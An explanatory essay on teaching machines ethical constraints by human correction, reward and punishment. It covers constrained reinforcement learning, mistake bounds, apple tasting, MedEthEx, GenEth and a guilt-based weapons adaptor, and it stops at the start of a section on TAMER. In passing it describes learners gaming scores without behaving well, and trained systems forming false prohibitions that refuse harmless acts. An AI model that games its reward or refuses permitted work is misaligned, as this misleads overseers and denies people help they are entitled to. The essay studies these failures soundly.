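# Teaching Ethical Constraints to a Machine by Human Correction, Reward and Punishment

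## What does it mean to teach a machine ethical constraints by correcting it?

Teaching by correction is one way to give a machine ethical limits. A person watches the machine work and objects when it does something wrong, and the objection changes how the machine behaves later. Suppose a hospital robot is programmed only to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards as fast as it can. It squeezes past a patient who is moving slowly down the corridor and knocks the patient's walking frame. The nurse who supervises the robot, its trainer, presses a button that registers disapproval. If the teaching works, the robot will wait behind the next patient, even though nobody programmed a rule against pushing past patients. It will also wait behind a patient in a wheelchair, though it has never encountered a wheelchair, and it will still overtake an empty trolley.

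The wheelchair and the trolley are the hard part, because a button press carries no information about patients, frames or corridors. The same press would fit a rule against speed, touching metal, or using that corridor before noon.

### The constrained decision problem

Researchers usually describe such a robot in terms of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores. The *state* is everything about the situation that is relevant to the robot's choice, such as its position, its load and the patient's location. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as move forward, wait or turn. The *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a map from states to probabilities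 over actions, so in the same state a robot may wait 90% of the time and push through 10% of the time. The *reward* is a number that scores each action for the task, perhaps a point for every delivery minus a small penalty for every second it takes. Training on reward alone favours whichever policy collects the most reward, so it favours pushing past a patient if that saves four seconds.

An ethical constraint needs a second number. A *cost function* scores how far an act breaks the constraints, and it stays separate from the reward. One of the most popular formulations in the survey by Wachi and colleagues then reads:

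$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi}(\rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi}(\rho) \le \xi$$

Here π (pi) is the policy, r is the reward, and c is the cost, which lies between 0 and 1 for each act. ρ (rho) is the distribution of situations in which a run can begin. V with the subscript r is the policy's average total reward over a run, with later rewards counting somewhat less. V with the subscript c is the same total for cost, and ξ (xi) is the threshold. The aim is to find the policy that does the task best among those whose average total cost stays at or below the threshold. This is called a constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. It remains a standard starting point, and *SGPC* (2026), a paper on a new method for safe reinforcement learning, opens its technical part with it.

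A limit on average cost can still allow individual violations. If every shove of a patient costs 1, later costs are not discounted, and the threshold is 0.1, a policy that shoves somebody once on one run in ten satisfies the constraint. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a chemical process that must not overheat: the formulation allows individual violations as long as the expected cost over many episodes stays below a set value. Such a limit is sensible for noise on a ward at night, but not for knocking patients over. In theory, setting the threshold to zero solves the problem, because costs are never negative and any shove would raise the average above zero. Wachi and colleagues also describe stricter versions, including one that requires the cost to stay within the limit at every step with probability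 one. Researchers use it where safety has to hold during the learning itself, as in planetary exploration and medical treatment.

All these versions assume that the cost function is given. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which the environment supplies a cost signal alongside the reward. The hospital robot gets no such signal. Its cost function exists, if anywhere, in the nurse's judgement, and her responses are the only evidence of it. Teaching by correction is therefore a constrained decision problem in which the most important term, the cost function, is missing. A threshold of zero does little for a robot that doesn't know which acts carry a cost. Either it pushes somebody and the nurse objects, or she stops it in time.

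### What each signal tells the learner

The nurse has several ways to respond, and they differ a good deal in how much they convey.

| Signal | What the nurse does | What the robot can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Presses "good" after the robot waits | Waiting here was acceptable |
| Punishment | Presses "bad" after it pushes past | Something about that act was wrong |
| Intervention | Hits the stop button as it speeds up | Carrying on would have been worse than standing still |
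| Correction | Steers it back behind the patient | This path was better than the one it took |
| Stated reason | Tells it that patients can fall when something crowds them | Which feature mattered, and where else it will matter |

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts feedback by what the person giving it is trying to do, and uses a household robot as an example. An owner can evaluate (she disliked the way it cleaned the furniture), instruct (it should use a different cleaner) or describe (wooden surfaces of this type always need a special cleaner). Only the description applies directly to furniture the robot has not yet cleaned. The paper also separates feedback on what the person has observed from feedback on hypothetical cases. A trainer who has only a "bad" button can object after the robot wets a carpet but cannot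 warn it beforehand to keep the mop off carpets.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes corrections from interventions by timing. A correction comes after the act, so the learner can compare the corrected path with its own recorded one. An intervention cuts the act short, so the learner can only estimate what it would have done. For example, a nurse who stops a robot a metre from a patient protects the patient, but the robot collects no evidence about whether it would have hit anyone. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change to a stretch of imperfect behaviour that improves it. A correction therefore shows the learner that the new path is better than the old one, but not whether it is good enough or which part of the change mattered.

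Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, put a measure on these differences. They treat the trainer's standard as a set of weights w on features of a path, and every signal as a preference for one path over another. If Φ⁺ lists the features of the preferred path and Φ⁻ those of the other, each signal yields an inequality,

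$$w^{\top}(\Phi^{+} - \Phi^{-}) \ge 0$$

which rules out every set of weights that would have ranked the two paths the wrong way round. The fewer sets of weights survive, the more the signal has taught. With five signals of a single kind, in one simulated environment, demonstrations of good behaviour left the smallest region of possible weights and emergency stops left the largest. With an unlimited supply the order changed: comparisons between two paths narrowed the region most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and, last again, emergency stops. The stop button does the most for the patient and explains the least. This analysis assumes a trainer who never ranks two paths wrongly, which no nurse manages over a long shift. And even unlimited feedback from one environment left some weights undecided, so a robot that has trained only in one wide corridor may carry an untested rule into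 a narrow one.

A result from outside ethics suggests that explaining an error helps a machine fix it more than only saying that its answer is wrong. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model told only that its solution was incorrect repaired none of its failures in four attempts. With a written critique that pinpointed the errors and suggested revisions, it repaired 27.6%. Whether reasons have the same advantage in moral matters is a separate dispute.

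Verbal corrections differ in how long they last, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole survey on this difference. Telling a model that step 3 of a calculation has an error can redirect the current attempt without changing the model. Unless the system stores the message in a memory, the next attempt starts from the same place. In the same way, a robot that halts on command but then pushes past the next patient has not learned from the correction. Feedback changes all later behaviour only when training uses it to update the model's internal weights, and some training methods first reduce the words to a single number.

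### Turing's child machine

The idea of training a machine by reward and punishment is as old as the stored-program computer. Alan Turing discussed it in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996), in *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, reconstruct his design, which he called a P-type machine. It begins with a table that should specify what the machine does next in each state, but most of the entries are blank. When the machine reaches a blank, it fills the entry at random and marks it as tentative. The trainer can then send a pleasure signal, which makes every tentative entry permanent, or a pain signal, which cancels them all. The weakness of this design is that a pain signal cancels the good guesses along with the bad one. Turing still trained one such machine, on paper and with an added memory tape, into a universal machine, one that can run any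 program.

Two years later Turing (1950) proposed that engineers program something like a child's mind and educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. A punishment signal should make the events that shortly preceded it unlikely to recur, while a reward signal should make the events before it more likely to recur. He noted that these definitions do not presuppose any feelings in the machine. In his own experiments he had taught a child machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox to count the work as a real success.

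Turing wrote that reward and punishment "can at best be a part of the teaching process", because a teacher with no other way to communicate can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments she gives. In his example, a child who had to discover a poem by Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", would take many blows to learn it. He concluded that the machine also needs "unemotional" channels through which the teacher can give it orders in a language. These orders would greatly reduce the number of punishments.

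Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe each of the robot's encounters in the corridor, such as whether there is a patient, whether it is night, and whether the load is urgent. That makes 1,024 distinct situations. If any combination of them might be off limits, the nurse has to give a verdict on every one. But if the robot's designers assume that a single fact decides the matter, the nurse can identify it with four well-chosen verdicts, or just name it. Teaching by punishment alone is practical only because designers build in assumptions about which rules are likely, and those assumptions can be wrong.

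Turing was writing about intelligence, not ethical constraints, but he described learning as "a search for a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher" and expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what goes on inside the pupil. Together, these remarks raise the worry that behaviour can satisfy the teacher without coming from the rule the teacher had in mind.

### Rules from above and morality from experience

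The field of machine ethics studies how to make a machine's own conduct acceptable. *Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) divides the available methods into top-down approaches, bottom-up approaches and hybrids of the two. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) places them on a continuum instead. At the top-down end, people write explicit rules before the machine starts work. Such rules are easy to inspect, and a regulator can tell when the machine has broken one, but they are hard to write. Tennant and colleagues cite Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being, and note that it is still very difficult to give a robot a general definition of "harm". Rules can also conflict. A hospital robot told never to block a corridor and never to overtake a patient cannot obey both rules when it is behind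 a patient using a walking frame.

At the bottom-up end, the system infers what people value from their behaviour or feedback. It can pick up preferences that nobody thought to write down, and some of what it learns will carry over to new situations. Tennant and colleagues also note that learning takes many examples, that the system may find ways to score well without behaving well, and that anyone who can tamper with the data can change the values it learns.

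Learning from demonstrations belongs at this end too, but unlike a correction, a demonstration can leave unclear what is forbidden. If the nurse drove the robot by hand for a week, the record would contain plenty of waiting and no pushing, but it would not show whether pushing is forbidden or the occasion never arose. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* notes that a demonstration does not depend on anything the learner has done, and that designers generally assume it is optimal. A correction responds to the learner's own conduct, so it applies to acts the learner actually tries. The drawback is that the learner has to try them, or at least begin to.

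Examples of forbidden things can help here. *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) describes a film recommender for which a parent supplies examples of films a child may and may not watch. The system learns the limit from those examples and keeps it separate from the ratings it otherwise tries to raise. But the parent has to think of the examples when setting up the account, whereas the nurse only has to recognise a wrong when she sees one.

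Correcting a machine with a button is at the bottom-up end of the continuum. The method moves toward the middle when the trainer also gives reasons, because a reason is a small top-down rule, given one case at a time. Tennant and colleagues favour the middle and object that most popular techniques are at the extremes.

### How to judge a method

Whatever the mixture, the success of such a method depends on three quantities. The first is the number of violations during learning, which here means the shoves that happen before the machine learns not to shove. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) uses a *cost rate*, the sum of all costs divided by the number of training steps. At a cost of 1 per shove, 40 shoves in 10,000 steps give a rate of 0.004. This rate includes harm that a test of the finished policy would miss, but it doesn't show whether the shoves all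 came on the first day or were still happening on the last.

False prohibitions are harder to detect. After a few punishments near patients, the robot may refuse to pass anyone, including a porter who is waving it through. A needless wait breaks no constraint, so in the constrained decision problem it appears only as lost reward. If the robot refuses an act that would have helped somebody without speeding the delivery, such as backing up to let a bed through, it doesn't even lose reward. To find false prohibitions, somebody has to test the trained policy on acts that the trainer would accept and count the refusals.

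Correction also takes the trainer's time, which is easy to undercount. A nurse who presses the button only twice in an eight-hour shift still has to watch the machine for all eight hours.

Violations, needless refusals and the trainer's workload trade off against one another. A robot that never leaves its charging bay commits no violations, but it delivers no medicines either. With a *permissive start*, which treats every act as allowed until feedback forbids it, the robot's mistakes are violations. With a *prohibitive start*, which treats every act as forbidden until the trainer allows it, its mistakes are needless refusals, and the nurse training it spends her day granting permissions. She can limit both kinds of mistake by walking beside the robot all day, but then having it carry the medicines saves her no time.

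## How can a learner start with no constraints and add them one correction at a time?

With a permissive start, the hospital robot begins its first morning with a delivery task, a map of the wards and an empty list of constraints. From then on it repeats the same steps. It picks whichever act serves the delivery best among those its list does not exclude, and performs it. The nurse objects or stays silent. If she objects, the robot adds a constraint that covers what it just did, or tightens one it already has, and works out a new policy under the longer list. Write Cₜ for everything the list excludes after t objections. Then

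$$C_0=\varnothing, \qquad C_{t+1}=C_t\cup E(s,a)$$

where s is the situation, a is the act the nurse objected to, and E(s,a) is the set of situations and acts that the robot excludes because of her objection. Between objections the robot follows the policy that collects the most task reward without choosing anything in Cₜ.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what E should contain. After an objection, the robot chooses the best remaining act for the task, and the second-fastest way past a patient is usually very similar to the fastest. If E contains only the exact act the nurse saw, a robot that shoved a walking frame at 1.5 metres per second can shove the next one at 1.4. It then works through the violations, starting with those that save the most time, and the nurse has to object to every one.

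### Memorising the act or excluding a class

Suppose the corridors are divided into 40 stretches, the robot has a patient, a porter or nobody ahead of it, and its load is urgent or routine. That makes 240 situations in which it might speed up. The nurse's standard forbids speeding up behind a patient, which applies in 80 of those situations. She objects once, when the robot speeds up behind a patient on stretch 12 while carrying a routine load.

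A robot that memorises the exact situation excludes one of the 240 situations and may need 79 more objections to learn the rest. If it attributes the objection to the stretch of corridor, it excludes six situations at a time. After 40 objections it no longer speeds up anywhere, and 160 of its 240 exclusions are false prohibitions. If it attributes the objection to the presence of any person, one objection is enough, but 80 of the resulting exclusions are false prohibitions involving porters. Only a robot that attributes the objection to the presence of a patient learns the correct constraint from one objection.

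*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes constraints on actions, on being in particular states, and on acting in the presence of particular features. An action constraint would stop the robot from ever speeding up, a state constraint would keep it off stretch 12, and a feature constraint would slow it down behind patients. The practical argument for feature constraints is that they can transfer to new settings. A constraint tied to patients still applies on a ward with a different floor plan, where a ban on stretch 12 would be useless. Glazier and colleagues built their method around features partly for this reason.

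Their system learns from demonstrations, so it has to infer what is forbidden from what people don't do. They criticise an earlier method that counted how often each action occurred in the demonstrations. Because an act can be rare without being wrong, that method was likely to find many constraints that weren't real. They instead look for the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the demonstrations. The same preference for short explanations helps a learner that works from corrections, but only from the second objection onwards. After one objection, a constraint about stretch 12 and a constraint about patients are equally short explanations. If the nurse then objects on stretch 20, again with a patient ahead, one constraint about patients explains both objections, while explaining them by corridor takes two.

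### Sixteen speeds and one limit

Corrections are easy to count when the constraint limits a single feature that comes in degrees, such as speed. Suppose the robot has 16 speed levels for use near people, and the nurse would accept levels 1 to 3 and object to anything faster. The robot starts with the information that some limit exists between 1 and 16, and that if one speed is too fast, every higher speed is too.

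With a permissive start, the robot first drives at level 16. If it lowers its limit by one after each objection, it tries 15, 14 and so on down to 4, and commits 13 violations before it settles at 3.

The learner does much better if each trial halves the range of possible limits. It tries level 9, and the nurse objects, so the limit is between 1 and 8. It tries 5, she objects again, and the limit is between 1 and 4. Level 3 brings no objection, which leaves 3 and 4. She objects to level 4, so the limit is 3. The learner found it in four trials, with three violations.

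With a prohibitive start, the robot asks permission instead of learning by trial. It stands still and asks the nurse whether it may use level 1, then 2, then 3, then 4. The nurse says yes to the first three and no to the fourth, so the robot learns the limit in four questions without hurting anyone.

The comparison depends on where the limit happens to be, as a second column for a limit of 12 makes clear.

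| Method | True limit 3 | True limit 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 16, drop one level after each objection | 13 violations | 4 violations |
| Try the middle of the remaining range | 4 trials, 3 violations | 4 trials, 1 violation |
| Start at 1, creep up until the nurse objects | 4 trials, 1 violation | 13 trials, 1 violation |
| Ask before each increase | 4 questions, no violations | 13 questions, no violations |
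| Ask about the middle of the remaining range | 4 questions, no violations | 4 questions, no violations |

Asking by halves is faster than asking for one more level at a time, but the nurse has to judge level 9 without having seen it, and people may answer such questions badly. When each request is for one more level, she can compare it with what the robot is doing in front of her.

The number of violations also doesn't measure how severe they are. With a limit of 3, the total number of levels by which the robot exceeds it is 91 when stepping down from 16, 9 when halving and 1 when creeping upwards. Halving is the quickest way to find the limit by trial, but its first trial is at three times the limit, so it is a poor choice where avoiding a single bad violation matters more than finding the limit quickly.

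### What learning theory guarantees

Halving has a well-known guarantee on how many errors it can make. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studied a learner that receives descriptions of cases one at a time. For each case, it predicts one of two answers and then finds out whether it was right. Every error counts because there is no separate training period. A *mistake bound* limits the total number of errors, whatever the true rule is and in whatever order the cases arrive.

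The halving algorithm keeps a list of every rule that fits all the answers so far, and predicts whatever the majority of those rules predict. If the prediction is wrong, at least half of the rules were wrong, and the algorithm removes them. A list of |C| candidate rules can be halved at most log₂|C| times before only the true rule is left, so the algorithm makes at most that many mistakes. With 16 possible speed limits, it makes at most four. The robot committed three violations when the limit was 3, and would have committed all four if the limit had been 1.

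The bound also measures how much assumptions about likely rules help the robot. For the ten yes-or-no facts and their 1,024 situations, it is 1,024 mistakes if any collection of situations might be forbidden, which is no better than memorising, and three if a single fact decides the matter. If the rule forbids an act whenever at least one of several facts holds, such as a patient ahead or a wet floor, there are 1,024 possible rules and the bound is ten mistakes. Littlestone's main result is a practical algorithm for rules of this kind, whose mistakes grow only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant facts. Designers can therefore let the robot register the time of day, the colour of the floor and a hundred other irrelevant things without adding a violation for each one.

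Memorising works well in one case, when exactly one of the 1,024 situations is forbidden, but ethical constraints are seldom that narrow. In this case, Littlestone's halving algorithm makes at most one mistake, because it predicts "acceptable" for every situation until someone objects.

The guarantee limits how many mistakes the robot makes, but not when it makes them. Littlestone points out that a learner could face the same familiar case many times before it meets one it cannot yet answer. A robot with a bound of four violations might commit one in its first hour and the other three in its third year, after the nurse has stopped watching. The guarantee also holds only if the true rule is on the list and every answer is correct. Suppose the nurse presses "bad" by accident when the robot tries level 3. The halving robot rules out every limit of 3 or more, tries level 2, meets no objection,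 and stays at level 2 permanently.

### Why objections never lift a false prohibition

That robot now has a false prohibition on level 3, and further objections cannot remove it. People object only to what the robot does, and it now avoids level 3. Each objection adds to Cₜ, and no step in the loop removes anything from it.

A cleverer learner can drop a ban without permission. When the robot replaced its bans on stretches 12 and 20 with a single ban about patients, it could then speed up on those stretches when they were empty, based on a guess about what the nurse probably meant. Her objections fitted the old and new rules equally well. Any set of objections also fits a rule that forbids everything, so no number of them is evidence that an act is acceptable.

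Learning theorists call a version of this problem *apple tasting*. The learner sees a series of apples and can find out whether one is good only by eating it. In Littlestone's model the learner gets feedback after every prediction, but here it gets feedback only when it predicts "good" and takes a bite. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) has the learner record the true label for each apple it tastes and a star, meaning no feedback, for each one it refuses. A robot that refuses to pass porters likewise gets no feedback on its refusals.

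A learner can still learn even though it gets no feedback on the apples it refuses. *Apple Tasting* (2023) counts a family of rules as learnable under this condition if the learner's mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the family grow more slowly than the number of rounds. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose which apple to consider next, which suits a robot that can choose what to try. They prove that when some rule in the family is exactly right, the number of mistakes follows one of four patterns, depending on the family: it stays below a fixed ceiling, grows at most logarithmically with the number of apples, grows roughly with the square root of that number, or grows in proportion to it, in which case the learner never really learns.

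Speed limits are among the easiest constraints to learn. A robot that starts at level 1 and raises its speed one level at a time until someone objects makes one mistake, whether there are 16 levels or 16,000. This works because the robot learns something about the next speed from each one that is accepted.

The learner makes many more mistakes when the acts have no such order. Suppose 100 kinds of shortcut through the hospital come up 100 times each, and either all of them are forbidden or all but one. The robot commits up to 100 violations if it tries each kind once, and may miss 100 chances to take a harmless shortcut if it never tries any. Either policy risks about 100 mistakes, the square root of the 10,000 choices the robot faces. Devale and colleagues prove that no method does much better on families of this sort, even one that chooses its own order.

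They count a bad bite and a wasted apple as equally serious, which a hospital would not. If one shove is as bad as 50 needless waits, the robot should experiment much less, and it will keep more of its false prohibitions. That tradeoff is reasonable when the forbidden act could break a hip, but someone other than the robot has to notice the false prohibitions that remain.

The remedy is feedback that doesn't require the robot to do the forbidden act first, such as explicit permission. When the porter waves the robot through and the nurse says it may pass, the robot can remove that case from Cₜ, along with whatever class of cases it takes her to mean. It can get that class wrong and conclude that it may pass anybody. But unlike a false prohibition, that mistake will lead the robot to act, and the nurse's objection will correct it.

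Praise is weaker than permission here. If the nurse presses "good" whenever the robot waits behind a patient, its ban on passing porters doesn't change. Praise helps most when it comes early. If she has already praised the robot for passing a porter and later objects to its passing a patient, it can't conclude that she objects to its passing any person ahead, so it never forms the 80 false prohibitions.

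A robot that starts with actions forbidden by default gets its permissions by asking. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) models a learner that can either act or ask a mentor, who then shows what she would do in that situation. Each act has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to keep the product of those probabilities high. An agent that is 99% safe on each of 100 steps has only about a 37% chance of getting through all of them safely. The learner should end up avoiding catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks should fall towards zero. Without the second aim the problem would be trivial, since a robot that always asks does exactly as well as the mentor.

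### MedEthEx and GenEth

Some of the earliest programs to learn ethical rules from verdicts started out permissive. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises on one medical dilemma. A competent adult patient refuses a treatment, and the health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores each option from −2 to +2 on how far it satisfies or violates each of three duties: to prevent harm, to do good, and to respect the patient's autonomy. The ethicist then says which option is right.

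The program trained on four of the eighteen possible combinations of scores. In one case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the right answer is to accept the refusal. In another, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself he doesn't have the disease, and the right answer is to try again to persuade him. The program derived a principle from these and two other cases that also covered the remaining fourteen combinations. The principle is that the worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate the duty to prevent harm to any degree, or severely violate the duty to do good.

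Learning this much from four verdicts is impressive, but it relies on large assumptions. The program learns a set of alternative clauses, each with a minimum score difference for every duty, and an option counts as preferable if it meets any one clause. One clause comes from the case of a patient who refuses a drug because he has heard false rumours about it. The program extends that clause well beyond the case and treats everything it covers as acceptable until a verdict shows otherwise. As a result, an option that is one point worse on all three duties still counts as preferable. No combination in this dilemma has those values, so the mistake does no harm here, but it could in a different dilemma. Anderson and colleagues say that the program will modify a clause when a negative case falls within it. This is the usual permissive start, except that the correction comes from an ethicist's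 counterexample instead of a nurse pressing a button.

Anderson and Anderson (2014) turned the method into a general tool called GenEth. It starts with a principle under which all acts are equally good. In their example, a car may take over from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the ethicist says that the car should leave the driver in control. Leaving the driver in control scores two points better than taking over on respect for the driver's autonomy, and the same on everything else. GenEth also generates the reverse case, in which taking over would be right, and marks it as false. It then raises its minimum scores until the false case no longer passes. After this, an act is acceptable unless it is at least two points worse for autonomy than the alternative.

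In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist says the car should take over. The principle now rejects taking over, which is two points worse for autonomy, and accepts the wrong act. GenEth goes back to the most general principle and works through both cases again. The resulting principle accepts an act if it is no more than one point worse on both staying in lane and autonomy, or if it is at least one point better on staying in lane.

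GenEth can therefore loosen conditions as well as tighten them. The second verdict tightened one condition and loosened another, which was possible because every verdict specifies both a right act and a wrong one. A nurse who presses "bad" identifies only the wrong act.

GenEth also handles contradictions sensibly. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, and both verdicts are correct, the description must have left something out, so the program prompts for a new feature or a finer scale. A robot that represents everyone in the corridor as "person ahead" would face this problem as soon as the nurse objected to its passing a patient and approved of its passing a porter.

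To test the learned principles, Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions from four domains to five ethicists, who agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. That figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time, and 60% of the questions came from the training cases. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, about 85%. At least three of the five ethicists agreed with the system on each question, so the principles seem to capture something that ethicists share in these narrow domains.

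Neither program learned while in use. The ethicist taught GenEth by describing cases instead of watching a robot, so nobody had to suffer a violation for it to learn. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, a popular account of a robot built on this work, states that the learning took place while the software was being designed. The engineers then wrote the finished principle into a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. If the robot had pestered somebody and that person had objected, its principle would not have changed.

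### The ethical adaptor

Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, presented a military robotics prototype that does change while it works, using a model of guilt to alter a robot's behaviour. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe it in more detail. The robot, a simulated armed aircraft, starts with prohibitions that programmers have written from the laws of war, and a separate component checks every strike against them. The adaptor is for cases where something goes wrong despite these checks.

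"Guilt" here is only a number, and Arkin and colleagues stress that the robot feels nothing. The number rises when an operator criticises the robot, or when a strike does more damage than the robot had estimated. Each class of weapon has a guilt threshold, which is lower for more destructive classes. When guilt passes a class's threshold, the robot loses that class for the rest of the mission. If guilt reaches a set maximum, the robot loses all its weapons and can only do work such as reconnaissance.

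In the worked scenario the aircraft bombs a target and expects no civilian harm. Two civilians die and a nearby building suffers bad damage. The adaptor adds 2 × 1 for the deaths, 50 for having underestimated civilian casualties and 25 for having underestimated the damage to the building, then multiplies the total by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance:

$$0.75 \times (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75$$

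This is enough to switch off the bombs. The aircraft then attacks a second target with missiles and again kills more civilians than predicted. Its guilt value reaches the maximum of 100, which switches off its remaining weapons. Arkin and colleagues call the numbers arbitrary and offer the scenario only as a proof of concept.

The second strike shows that the adaptor restricted how destructive the robot could be without learning what had made the first strike wrong. A hospital robot corrected this way after shoving a patient would move more slowly in every corridor but could still shove the next patient. The weights are also open to objection. The robot's check on itself responds to surprise, so civilian deaths it had correctly predicted would add nothing. The same deaths also produce less guilt when the mission is more important, so a high-priority mission would have lowered the total to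 38.5.

Guilt can only rise during a mission. The resulting restriction on weapons lasts until people review the mission afterwards, unless a human operator explicitly takes responsibility for overriding it. This one-way design is easy to defend for an armed robot, because missing a target is less serious than wrongly killing people. Arkin and colleagues also intended the review to add new prohibitions to the robot's list, which would have made the adaptor a true case of learning by correction. They had not implemented that part, so the adaptor they built can tighten limits on weapons but cannot learn new constraints.

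### Where a learned constraint is kept

GenEth keeps its principle as a list of readable clauses and can trace each clause back to the cases that produced it. If the hospital robot worked this way, a nurse who found it stuck behind a porter could look up the clause responsible, find the objection behind it and delete the clause. However, somebody has to supply the features, and the list gives no useful guidance in situations its features don't describe.

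A classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into "allowed" and "forbidden", can draw more complicated boundaries. Anderson and Anderson rejected one common type, the support vector machine, because its models give almost no insight into their decisions. They also tried decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, but the resulting rule covered fewer cases outside its training set than GenEth's and was harder to read. With a classifier, the nurse can find a false prohibition only by trying cases and counting refusals, and can correct it only by adding examples and training again.

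When a neural network chooses the robot's actions directly, training spreads a constraint over the same weights that control steering and braking. The network may extend the constraint to wheelchairs on its own, but nobody can delete it like a line from a list, and later training on another task can gradually erase it, as has happened with game-playing agents.

Language-model assistants can also store corrections as plain text. Suppose a user tells an assistant that handles her email not to copy her manager into messages about her sick leave. Like other verbal corrections, this one lasts only for the current conversation unless the assistant's software saves it to a memory file or the user adds it to her standing instructions.

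Saving it brings back the problem of E, because the assistant has to put the correction into a note, which can be too narrow or too broad. A note that says "don't copy the manager into Tuesday's email about sick leave" covers only the act that was punished. If the note says "don't copy the manager into emails", it is a false prohibition, and the manager stops receiving invoices. As with other false prohibitions, the user may not notice for weeks, because she sees no wrong action to object to. If she had given her reason, that her health is private, the assistant would have had a better chance of writing the right note.

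Even a good note can go unused, because some assistants load only the saved notes that seem relevant to the request. A note about sick leave may not be loaded when the user asks for a message about a hospital appointment. Notes can also conflict as they accumulate. If she later asks the assistant to copy her manager into everything about the team's schedule, both instructions apply to a message about her absence on Friday, and the assistant has to decide which one she meant to take priority.

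Retention and extension are therefore separate abilities, and a fair test has to measure both. The tester corrects the assistant once, starts a new conversation, and gives it three requests. The first repeats the original case to check whether the assistant has retained the correction. The second is a new case of the same kind, such as the hospital appointment, and corresponds to the wheelchair in the corridor. The third only looks similar, such as an email about a colleague's training leave, and corresponds to the empty trolley. An assistant that leaves the manager out of all three has followed the correction but also learned a false prohibition, which a test that only counted repeated mistakes would miss.

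Because the notes are text, a user who finds the broad one can reword it in a few seconds, which nobody can do with a network's weights. But she has to know that the note exists and suspect that it is causing the trouble. The assistant could save her the search by asking, the first time an invoice comes up, whether she meant her rule about the manager to cover it.

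## Should moral disapproval be a lower reward or a separate signal?

Suppose the hospital robot earns 10 points for a delivery if it pushes past a patient on the way, and 5 points if it waits behind her. If the nurse's disapproval takes away 3 points, pushing past still earns 7. A robot that maximises its points will therefore keep pushing past, because the extra points outweigh the penalty.

A punishment of 6 points would stop the robot, but only while nothing else changes. If the hospital doubles the points for deliveries, pushing past earns 20 and waiting earns 10, so 6 points is again too little. It is also too little if the nurse notices only half of the shoves, because the robot then loses only 3 points per shove on average. A robot that removes forbidden acts from its options before comparing points will wait in all of these cases, once it has learned that shoving is forbidden.

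### Penalties, filters and multipliers

A *penalty* subtracts something from the reward for every violation. With r for the task reward and c for the cost, as before, the robot maximises

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a)$$

where λ (lambda) is the price of a violation, which the designer fixes in advance. If a shove has a cost of 1, any price above 5 stops the robot in the first example, and any price below 5 changes nothing.

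A *filter* leaves the reward alone and narrows the choice:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a\,:\,c(s,a)=0} Q(s,a)$$

Here Q(s,a) is the total reward the robot expects if it takes act a now and does its best afterwards. The robot compares only acts with zero cost, so no amount of reward can make it choose a forbidden act.

A *Lagrange multiplier* is a penalty whose price changes during training. After each round, the system compares the average cost c̄ with the threshold ξ and adjusts the price:

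$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\bar{c} - \xi)\bigr)$$

The number α sets how fast the penalty weight changes. With α = 1, a threshold of 0.1 and a starting weight of zero, the robot at first shoves every patient, so the average cost is 1 and the weight rises by 0.9 per round. After six rounds the weight reaches 5.4, and the robot starts to wait. The average cost is then zero, and the weight falls by 0.1 per round until it reaches 4.9 and the robot shoves again for one round. From then on the robot shoves in one round out of ten, so its average cost matches the threshold.

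The method is attractive because nobody had to work out the 5-point penalty for a shove beforehand. But the robot had to shove people for six rounds to find that penalty. With a threshold of zero, the penalty would never fall and the shoving would stop for good, though only after the first few rounds.

### TAMER and the single button

All three methods require information about which acts carry a cost, and a trainer with one pair of buttons has trouble conveying it. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method for learning from such buttons. TAMER assumes that the trainer's approval follows some function H, which gives a number to every act in every situation. The learner estimates this function as Ĥ and always takes the act with the highest estimated value.

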